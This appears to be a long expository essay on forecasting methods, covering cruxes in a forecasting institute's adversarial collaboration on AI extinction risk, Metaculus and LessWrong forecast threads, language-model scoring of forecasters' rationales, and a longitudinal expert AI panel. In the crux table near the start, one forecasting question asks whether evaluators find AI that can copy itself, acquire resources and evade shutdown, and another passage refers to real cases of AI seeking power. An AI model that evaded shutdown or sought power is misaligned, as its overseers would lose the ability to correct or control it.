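Participants gave P(U), P(C) and P(U if C), and the researchers calculated P(U if not C). Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a catastrophe (U) a 20% chance and a warning sign (C) a 30% chance, and would raise the first estimate to 40% if the sign appeared. If it does not appear, the estimate must fall to (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70, or about 11.4%. If the forecaster had given the sign a 60% chance, no value of P(U if not C) would be consistent with these estimates, because 0.60 × 0.40 is 0.24, more than the 0.20 given for P(U). Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total.

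The *value of information* measures how much somebody expects to learn from a crux. It is

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the average improvement in log score from using q instead of p when q is the right probability. With logarithms to base 10, which match the published figures, D in the example is 0.045 if the sign appears and 0.011 if it does not. The value of information is therefore 0.30 × 0.045 + 0.70 × 0.011, or about 0.022. A crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so this crux is worth about 10% of perfect information.

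A crux has no value for someone whose estimate would stay the same however it resolved. *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data for the project, includes a sceptic who put the probability of the catastrophe at 3% whether or not AI-assisted cyberattacks became common and a security breach killed or injured a hundred people.

The *value of discrimination* measures how much a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. A second person, a sceptic, might start at 1%, give the warning sign a 5% chance, and move to 5% if it appeared.

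| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the sign appears | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| If it does not | 11.4% | 0.8% | 10.6 points |

The researchers average the two possible gaps using a single probability for the sign, which they get from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Here that probability is 13.1%, so the expected gap is 0.131 × 35 + 0.869 × 10.6, or 13.8 points. The published measure replaces the gap in points with D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are the two estimates. The value of discrimination is today's gap minus the expected gap, and a negative value means the crux is expected to widen the gap. In the example, the published measure is 0.265 today and is expected to fall to 0.162, a reduction of 39%.

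The reduction depends on the two people disagreeing about the sign as well as the catastrophe. If both had given the sign a 30% chance, coherent estimates would have kept the expected gap at exactly 19 points, provided the concerned forecaster's estimate remained higher. The gap could not have shrunk on the researchers' measure either. Two people who assign the same probabilities to events by 2030, and disagree only about what follows, therefore have no convergent crux.

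### The best cruxes and how little they would settle

The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. The table shows four of the stronger cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be coherent, even though one person's answers should be.

| Crux, resolving by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
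|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

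The first crux concerns findings by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. In its two versions, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. In the report's worked example, Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and Yael, who was concerned, started at 22.9%. A "yes" would widen their gap from 22.7 points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19.

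The expected reduction in disagreement for this pair is 5.35% on the researchers' measure. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 percentage points, although averaging the two gaps directly gives 1.0. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would be expected to remain after learning the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks.

Most of that convergence would come from a "no", which would make concerned participants slightly less worried. A "yes" would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but that sceptic gives it only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found some of the definitions confusing, and thought one criterion much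 harder than the rest for models built to run on specialised hardware.

For each side, the most informative crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' crux, about superforecasters, had 1.15% of the value of perfect information for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. The concerned side's crux, about safety researchers, had 2.43% of that value for the concerned side and none for the median sceptic. Resolving this second crux should also push the sides apart, because both expected the answer to be "no", which would lead the concerned side to raise its estimates and leave most sceptics' estimates unchanged.

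Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that strong evidence had turned up. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the evidence, so there is no specific fact to investigate.

The remaining cruxes also mostly differed between the two groups. Concerned participants cared about progress in *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics cared about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Some popular questions had no informational value for the median person on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

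Much faster economic growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Across both sides, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect.

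These rankings are not very reliable. When the researchers resampled the participants, they found that most of the order among the sceptics' cruxes was due to chance. Thinking for longer could also reverse an answer. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes of thought, the median concerned participant put existential risk at 37% if this happened. After an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the estimate if it did not happen.

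People may also be bad at predicting how they will revise their estimates. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but three lowered theirs during the project because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer when the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

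| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Much of the agreement comes from broadening the outcome rather than lengthening the period. The concerned side's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, less than five times for the broader group of outcomes by the same date, and 1.3 times for that group over a thousand years. Sceptics who think AI could do terrible damage but would struggle to kill everyone can share much of the other side's worry and still give extinction a tiny probability.

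Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics pointed to slow adoption, limits in robotics and the many less common tasks that would still need people.

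This is useful to know even though nobody's mind changed. A government that wants to prevent any severe harm from AI has less reason to wait for the two sides to agree about extinction. The figures for the year 3023 show that some of the dispute is about when and how badly things go wrong, though they are hardly reliable forecasts.

### What the two sides took for granted

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their accounts of their opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents said. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side's case left out that side's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

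The argument matters because the two sides started from opposite defaults. If catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 12.5%. If survival instead requires three independent successes, each with a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 87.5%. Two people could agree on the chance of success at every step and still end up 75 percentage points apart. They would be disagreeing about what happens when some steps succeed and others fail, which no single test result in 2030 would settle.

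Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as part of a broader difference in worldview, in which concerned participants give more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Another commenter objected that this is unproven until somebody checks whether those participants reason the same way about other subjects. A third suggested that the difference might come from the positions themselves, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the historical record, while people who expect a break with it have to explain why.

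Readers also disagreed about whether the sceptics' refusal to change their minds counts against the case for concern. One superforecaster argued that a long, informal argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records after many hours. Others replied that the organisers had chosen these people for their scepticism. They added that the sceptics' records came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several concerned participants had done as well or better on those questions.

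The superforecaster answered that the tournament had not selected sceptics in this way, and its superforecasters had barely changed their estimates either. That helps, but the second project adds less evidence than it seems to, because anyone the tournament had persuaded to raise their estimate above 1% could not have joined as a sceptic.

It isn't clear how unusual such a result is. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had joined adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Several respondents described studies that had shown when each side's theory held. The AI participants had no new experiment, so they tried to change one another's minds mainly with arguments that many of them already knew.

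### Asking experts for better questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, separately tried to find better indicators by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for plausible events that would substantially change that probability. An event counted as plausible if it had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes on the assumption that an earlier event had happened. Linking events in this way produces a *conditional tree*, whose branches show how the estimate changes as events unfold.

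The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution rules, and eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

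| Question | Average share of perfect information |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (interviews) | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes, movement or other basic access (interviews) | 3.55% |
| A project to align highly capable AI succeeds (best platform question) | 0.28% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake. With only eight judges, one or two people with unusual views can shift an average a lot. The experts were also all highly concerned and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the project can't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion.

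A high-scoring question also may not give an early warning. The top question is about mass deaths from AI. People would learn a great deal about the danger from such an event, but by then much of the harm would have happened. An organiser might reasonably prefer a less informative question that resolves while there is still time to act.

The interview set also had a larger share of questions about concrete harms from AI (20%, compared with 7% of the platform set) and about alignment (20%, compared with 12%). This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which questions would help settle a dispute. The interview method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend fewer questions per interview and suggest that language models could do some of the work.

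### Testing the predicted revisions

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions run until 2030, and the participants would learn little about the risk from some of the answers. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving any of several famous mathematical problems that were unsolved in 2023, such as the Collatz conjecture.

The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of these problems and the median concerned participant gave it 10%, so the sceptics expected more of AI here. Neither group thought that solving one would change existential risk much. The sceptics' median estimate of that risk was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned participants' median estimates were 20% and 23.75%.

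When a question resolves, the organisers could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and check them against how they had said their estimates would change. Other news since 2023 would complicate the comparison, but the comparison would still be a rare test of whether people know what would change their minds.

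## What the records of public platforms show about comments and revisions

Most people who argue about forecasts online have no moderator or deadline and don't have to read what others have written. According to data in *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* (2023), Metaculus users had made about 1.1 million forecasts on more than 5,300 questions by March 2023, or about 2.3 forecasts per person on each question. Such records show who revises, who comments and who turns out to be accurate. They are much weaker evidence about whether revising or commenting improves accuracy, because people choose when to do either.

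### How Metaculus counts revisions and comments

Metaculus calls its group estimate the Community Prediction. It is a median of each forecaster's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones. Everyone can see it after an initial hidden period, though users can choose to keep it hidden.

The group estimate can change even if no one revises a forecast. In a simplified example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80% on all five days of a question, Bailey forecasts 60% for three days and then withdraws, and Cedar joins on the second day and stays at 20%. The group estimate, here an unweighted median, is 70% on the first day, 60% on the next two and 50% on the last two. Automatic withdrawal of old forecasts can also change the group estimate.

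Metaculus averages scores over time to encourage people to update their forecasts. Its Baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty in the right answer. Suppose somebody skips the first day of a five-day question, then forecasts 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. If the event happens, their daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, an average of 27. If they had left the forecast at 70% on the last day, the average would have been 23.

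For some purposes, Metaculus also calculates a *spot score*, which normally counts only the forecast in place when the site reveals the Community Prediction. This is the closest Metaculus comes to scoring blind estimates, although forecasters may already have read one another's comments.

Comments appear in a thread under the question. Readers can vote on whether a comment is good, indicate whether it changed their mind, and rate the impact of any "key factors" its author has listed. Upvotes make up 40% of the weekly comment ranking, and key-factor ratings make up 20%. Only votes from a comment's first seven days count, so a comment posted early on a ten-year question cannot win later, when events have shown how useful it was.

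Good Judgment Open works similarly but uses the Brier score, and it shows rationales alongside the forecasts they explain. Simpler tools omit most of these features. Foretold let small groups collect probability distributions in private. Elicit, which the research organisation Ought was developing in 2020, let people draw a distribution by assigning probabilities to ranges of dates, save it and paste a link to it into a discussion elsewhere.

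### One thread on when AI will match people

In August 2020, soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace invited readers of the forum LessWrong to use Elicit to forecast when human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Contributors to *Forecasting Thread* (2020) posted their probability distributions and explained their reasons. They could also overlay someone else's curve on their own to see where the two differed.

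Ngo's review, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, reports that fourteen people posted forecasts in the thread, with median dates ranging from June 2030 to after 2100. An average of the forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. Ngo counted two people who revised their forecasts in the thread, Ben Pace and Ethan Perez, and several who did so elsewhere. Tim Dettmers also corrected a graph.

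| Contributor | First version | Revised version | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 30% that people deliberately hold off building AGI | 15%, now including the collapse of civilisation | A reader's objection, a data-entry mistake and further thought |
| Perez | 5% that AGI does not arrive by 2100 | 15% | Feedback from another researcher |
| Dettmers | No probability on any date after 2037 | Remaining probability moved to "after 2100" | A friend's advice on how to enter "never" |

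Pace had mistakenly entered probability for 2080–2100 that belonged after 2100, and a reader had already taken the resulting dip in the curve for a prediction that AI research would stall for decades.

Perez's forecast shows how a reader can challenge one part of an estimate without rejecting the rest. Perez thought AGI might come from scaling up and combining existing methods, in three stages: human-level language, then vision, then the ability to act. Perez put the chances of success at 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 25%. The other 75% covered futures that need new breakthroughs, and Perez spread most of it evenly over the century. One reader found the sharp peak around 2029 suspicious. Perez explained that the peak came from the 25% and kept it, but changed the probability for "after 2100 or never".

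Dettmers, who took AGI to mean a system that never makes silly mistakes, thought it was physically impossible on ordinary computers and could arrive only through quantum computing, probably between 2035 and 2037. If AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, Dettmers would have largely agreed with Perez. Ngo argues that leaving AGI undefined was useful because it brought out differences like this one. A commenter replied that the resulting numbers were meaningless, since AGI could mean anything from software that replaces most menial workers to a system that matches every person at everything. The loose wording did help expose disagreements, but it also means that the median of June 2047 combines answers to different questions.

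The largest disagreement that anyone tried to turn into a bet was between Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 39% chance of AGI before 2030, and a contributor called SDM, who gave 5%. SDM doubted that a larger language model would learn to plan over long periods without further breakthroughs. Kokotajlo thought that existing trends could lead to AGI within five years. A reader proposed that SDM pay $78 if AGI arrived before 2030 and Kokotajlo pay $22 if it did not. By their own estimates, each would gain $17 on average. SDM accepted, but Kokotajlo answered that after AGI he would either be dead or have little use for money. By his estimate, he therefore had a 61% chance of losing $22 and little to gain from winning.

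Some larger revisions came later and from outside the thread. After a year, Kokotajlo's median had moved from about 2035 to 2030. In March 2022, another contributor reported moving to earlier dates after someone talked to them "for many hours" about scaling. In a comment on Ngo's review, Perez said he would have revised his forecast more if there had been an easy way to average distributions. Ngo then combined Perez's forecast with one based on the history of AI research, which moved Perez's median from 2046 to 2040. Perez said the result better reflected his beliefs, but worried that it counted some routes to AGI twice.

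A single thread of fourteen volunteers can't show how often discussion changes minds, but it does show that some revisions on such a platform correct the graph and have little to do with the subject. A researcher who saw only the before-and-after curves would have counted Dettmers's correction as a change of opinion about AI.

### Trying to move one person's estimate

A month earlier Ought had run a more controlled exercise, *Competition Amplify Rohin's Prediction on AGI Researchers*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, spent half an hour making a probability distribution for when most leading AGI researchers would agree that at least one safety problem had to be solved before building a superintelligent system. Commenters then tried to change his distribution and to predict what it would be after he read their arguments. Ought offered $200 for the best prediction and another $200 by lottery,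 in which a comment's chance of winning depended on how much Shah said it had changed his view.

Shah raised the probability that most of these researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability that they would not agree before 2100, if ever, from 35% to 40%. Perez won the prediction prize by assuming that Shah would not change his estimates much and guessing the direction of the change from the number of comments and their upvotes.

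Shah's replies help to explain why arguments often have little effect. Many commenters raised points he had already considered and told him which way to move his forecast. He wrote that he could have learned more if they had said what probability they thought the point implied. This is a good reason to put a number in a comment as well as in the forecast. Ruth already knows that licensing is slow, for example, but if Ines says that slow licensing alone keeps the chance below 5%, Ruth learns that they disagree about how much licensing matters.

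Shah recorded his estimate before reading anything and graded each comment afterwards, so Ought could tell which comments had influenced him. On most platforms, nobody knows which comments a forecaster has read. But Shah had agreed to spend two to five hours on the task, and Ought measured whether the comments persuaded him, not whether they made him more accurate.

### Why frequent revisers score well

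The best-known finding from platform records is that accurate forecasters revise often and by small amounts. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large revisions or to repeat their first answer. People who revised often also knew more about the subjects, looked at more information and were more open-minded.

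Part of this relationship comes from the way organisers score forecasts. Suppose two people put an event at 20%, and halfway through the forecasting period news makes 90% the right figure. One returns to enter 90% and the other never updates. If the event happens, their average Brier scores over the period are 0.325 and 0.64. They may have judged the news the same way. Returning made the first person's forecast more useful to anyone relying on it, but it does not show better judgment or any benefit from discussion.

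Another part comes from differences between people. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the number of forecasts someone made per question in the Good Judgment Project had a correlation of 0.52 with their accuracy over a season. This accuracy measure favours active people twice, because it scores each question over its whole life and then multiplies the average by the share of questions the person answered. But the number of forecasts also had a correlation of 0.09 with the accuracy of people's first forecasts. Later revisions cannot improve a first forecast, so frequent revisers must have been slightly better from the start.

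Researchers report in Scientific American that, in a randomised experiment, forecasters who received an hour of training later revised more often, in smaller steps, and became more accurate. This comes closer to showing that revising improves accuracy, but the training could have improved their judgment and changed their habits separately. To isolate the effect of revising, a platform could send reminders to revise to a random half of its users and compare the two groups' accuracy.

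Comparing questions instead of people seems to give the opposite result. On 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions, *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found that the more the Community Prediction moved during the second half of a question's life, the worse its Brier score was, with a correlation of 0.26. One reader wondered whether updating was useless or even harmful. Others pointed out that forecasts move most when there is surprising news, which also makes questions hard to predict. A careful forecaster who revises often may still do better than everyone else on those questions.

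The same analysis tested whether the Community Prediction moves too much for a rational forecaster. If an estimate of 50% is equally likely to become 60% or 40%, its squared movement is 0.01. Uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p), falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.24. Squared movement and the fall in uncertainty should match on average if updating is rational. On Metaculus the average movement was 0.024 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.019, close enough that the analysis could not rule out rational updating.

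Comment counts are even harder to interpret than revisions, because many comments contain no argument. Mellers and colleagues found that people who commented more were somewhat more accurate. But of the 424,764 rationales from the Good Judgment Project, about 175,000 were one of ten short stock phrases, and "Affirming prior forecast" appeared more than 37,000 times. Someone who clicked on that phrase every week would be counted as an active commenter.

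### What a language model found in the rationales

Karvetski and colleagues therefore studied what people wrote instead of how often they wrote. They kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts with rationales. Half of the rationales were no longer than 35 words.

The researchers listed sixty reasoning patterns, such as using past cases to find a base rate, oversimplifying, or relying on gut feeling. They used the language model GPT-4o to score each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern, for about $400 in total. They then combined the pattern scores into one quality score using LASSO, a statistical method that drops predictors that add little.

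To adjust for question difficulty, the researchers compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasters. If that median is 30%, a forecaster says 10% and the event does not happen, the median's Brier score is 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.01. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.08. The quality score correlated at 0.19 with this margin. Among people who had written at least ten qualifying rationales in a season, their quality score correlated at 0.51 with their accuracy over the season. Older methods of analysing text reached 0.06 for the first correlation and 0.39 for the second.

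A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, so the score is weak evidence of whether a particular forecast is right. The second correlation is much higher because luck has a large effect on one outcome but averages out over many. Even then, a person's accuracy in the previous season was a better guide (0.70, compared with 0.55 for the quality score in the same test), so the quality score is most useful for newcomers, who have no record.

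The quality score is more useful for finding bad forecasts than good ones. Forecasts in the lowest ninth by score were 0.13 Brier points worse than the crowd on average, and those in the third-lowest ninth were 0.04 worse. Above that, accuracy improved only slightly. Patterns associated with poor accuracy included extreme confidence, looking only for confirming evidence, and vague generalities. Concrete facts and attention to timing were associated with good accuracy, as was a rationale that matched the forecaster's number, though this last association may partly reflect care in filling in the form.

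GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of events between 2011 and 2015, which could have led it to give higher scores to rationales that favored the correct outcome. The researchers checked this with questions that resolved in 2025, after the training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46, so prior exposure to the outcomes cannot explain most of the result. The researchers do not claim that adopting these patterns, such as writing longer sentences about base rates, would make a forecaster more accurate.

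### Readers reward length

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. Karvetski and colleagues compared the model-based scores with the ratings of 5,190 of these rationales, each rated at least three times. They repeated the comparison on 42,809 rationales from a newer study, in which readers rated how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecasts.

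| Correlation with accuracy | Readers' ratings | Model-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, each forecast | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, each forecaster | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Newer study, each forecast | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Newer study, each forecaster | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Readers in the tournament were at a disadvantage because they saw only the text, while the model was also given the probability and could check whether the two matched. The researchers had also fitted the model-based score to accuracy in earlier seasons, but asked readers about usefulness. The difference between 0.40 and 0.50 is based on 141 forecasters and could be due to chance (p = 0.097). In the newer study, readers did slightly better than the model on individual forecasts. So the evidence does not show that people are generally worse than a language model at judging an argument.

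Readers clearly like long explanations. In the tournament, the correlation between ratings and the square root of the word count was 0.62, although length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy (−0.03). In the newer study, length was the strongest single predictor of ratings, at 0.53. Readers also hardly lowered their ratings for extreme confidence, although it was the strongest sign of a poor forecast.

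These correlations matter to any site that ranks comments by votes, because the top-rated comments are the ones most people would see. If ratings, length and accuracy roughly follow bell curves, the top-rated tenth of the tournament's rationales would be about 1.1 standard deviations longer than average but only 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. In the LessWrong thread, votes also set each forecast's weight in the average, so a long explanation could have pulled the group's date towards its author's view.

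Upvotes differ from five-point ratings, and inaccurate authors can also be worth reading. A long comment may include an article that helps Marek even if its author draws the wrong conclusion from it. The tournament's readers could revise their own forecasts after rating a rationale, but Karvetski and colleagues did not analyse those revisions. A site could find out which comments help by randomising their order and checking whose forecasts improve.

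Until somebody does that, a site could compare votes only among comments of similar length, or show the author's probability and past accuracy next to the text. A language model is better at identifying the weakest rationales than the best ones, so the site could also use one to move the weakest down the page. Contributors would soon learn to imitate the patterns that score well, though, so the site would have to keep checking the scores against outcomes.

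### Making long threads easier to use

Even with ranking, readers of a long thread can miss revisions and explanations. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo began debating Pace's forecast before noticing that Pace had replaced it with a substantially different one. Hundreds of short updates can also hide the few comments that explain something. Karvetski and colleagues used only first rationales, partly because later ones often just noted that time had passed. A site could show each person's first full explanation and current estimate, and collapse the routine updates between them.

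Ngo proposes organising the discussion by assumption. Contributors to the thread had mostly sorted their reasons into three groups without being asked: existing methods lead to AGI, new breakthroughs are necessary, or something prevents AGI this century. A template could ask everyone for the probability of each case and the likely dates if it is true, then calculate the overall distribution. Readers could then see whether two people disagree about the need for breakthroughs or about how long breakthroughs take. But a fixed list may exclude someone whose reasoning doesn't fit it, and Dettmers's argument about quantum computers might not have fitted.

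Metaculus has a related format, the *conditional pair*, which asks for the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. This would let Ruth and Ines record the crux they found for fusion power. Ines would enter 20% for a plant by 2035 if a regulator has licensed one by 2030, and Ruth would enter 5% if no regulator has. Metaculus scores only the half whose condition comes true, so Ines's 20% will not be tested if no regulator licenses a plant by 2030.

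## Repeated expert surveys whose reasons and errors are public

On Metaculus, people choose when to revise, so the group estimate can move only because different people revised that week. A *panel survey* avoids this by questioning the same people at set times. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began one on AI in June 2025 and plans to continue it for about three years. Panellists give reasons for their estimates but don't debate them.

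### A panel without debate

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three monthly surveys, or waves. At least one of them was answered by 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Each wave has five or six questions, which took the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. The institute pays a fee for each survey, plus prizes for accuracy and good rationales. Participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the three waves.

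Murphy and colleagues had panellists forecast without teams or discussion because debate in the tournament had mostly failed to resolve disagreements. Panellists therefore can't adjust their forecasts to match one another's within a wave, but the institute publishes the results afterwards, so anyone asked the same question again may have read what the others said.

Panellists also read the same background facts, so a mistake in those facts affects the whole panel. In one question, they forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. They were shown a current share of 2%, taken from an early draft of a study whose later version implies about 4%. The median expert forecast was 18%, nine times the figure shown but only about four times the revised one. The low starting figure may have lowered their forecasts.

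Without discussion, misreadings also last longer. The institute had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many panellists had misunderstood it. Another question was whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help, while people with low forecasts tended to require a contribution that mathematicians probably could not have made without AI. Ruth and Ines found a similar difference by talking, but the researchers found this one in the rationales, after panellists had submitted their estimates.

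### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

For quantities such as work hours, panellists usually give three figures, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each person's figures and average these distributions to get one for the whole panel. The variance of this pooled distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means.

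Suppose one forecaster's distribution has a mean of 20 and another's has a mean of 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. Each distribution has a variance of 10², or 100, so the average variance within a forecaster's distribution is 100. Each mean is 10 away from the overall mean of 30, so the variance between the two means is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from each source.

Murphy and colleagues found almost this split among the experts, with uncertainty within each person accounting for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between people for 51%. If the experts had all agreed on a central figure but stayed as uncertain as before, the pooled variance would have fallen by only about half. Among the public, uncertainty within each person accounted for 37%.

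On the work-hours question, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. The share of the variance due to people's own uncertainty, rather than disagreement between them, fell from 65% to 53%. Variance from people's own uncertainty grew about twelvefold, and variance from disagreement grew about twentyfold.

Disagreement can also account for a large share of the total variance because people are overconfident. If both forecasters in the example doubled their standard deviations to 20, the variance within each person would be 400, and disagreement would account for a fifth of the total instead of half, even though their central estimates stayed the same. The researchers also have to assume a shape for the tails of each distribution, because they ask only about its middle.

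The experts' fields explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a variance decomposition to find out why experts disagree about those effects. Most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. For instance, two economists might both give rapid progress a 25% chance, but one might expect annual growth of 3% if it happens and the other 8%. Better AI test scores would not settle their disagreement. The groups in the 2022 tournament were likewise closer on AI's abilities than on its effects.

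### What separates high forecasts from low ones

People with high forecasts mostly extended recent trends, and people with low forecasts mostly pointed to obstacles or to longer historical records.

| Question | Common reasons for high forecasts | Common reasons for low forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips | Waymo, the main operator, was more than doubling every year | Engineers have to adapt the cars to each city |
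| AI's share of American electricity use | Companies had announced enormous investments | Permits, power lines and cooling water limit construction |
| AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind's head had said it was close to solving a prize problem | Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years |
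| AI's impact on society by 2040 | Progress is exponential, and AI will improve AI | Exponential growth levels off, as it does in bacteria |

Some of these reasons are facts that one side had overlooked. Many people with low forecasts on the mathematics question noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution appears, which they thought nearly ruled out the earliest dates. Someone could have pointed this out to everybody in a single comment before they answered.

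Published reasons also let readers check an argument separately from the forecast it supports. One mathematician on the panel wrote that the current generation of AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics. De Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) that language models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. This undermines the mathematician's reason, whether or not the forecasts about driverless cars or electricity prove accurate.

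### A vote share reported as a probability

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. Because panellists were predicting one another's answers, as in the tournament's intersubjective forecasts, the institute could reward accuracy on a matter of judgment. It published the results on 10 November 2025 and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

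Readers on an online forum first complained that the institute had left out the words "best matching". Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and anyone who expected less had no lower option to choose. One of the report's authors agreed to restore the words but defended calling the figures probabilities. Readers then pointed out that the panellists had predicted shares of a vote, which differ from probabilities in the same way that a forecast of 55% of the vote for a candidate differs from a 55% chance that the candidate will win.

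These three invented panellists all expect "rapid" to get 23% of the vote on average.

| What the panellist expects in 2030 | Average share choosing "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does | 23% | 23% |
| Certainty that 23% will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| A 60% chance that it gets 35% and narrowly beats the other two, and a 40% chance that it gets 5% | 23% | 60% |

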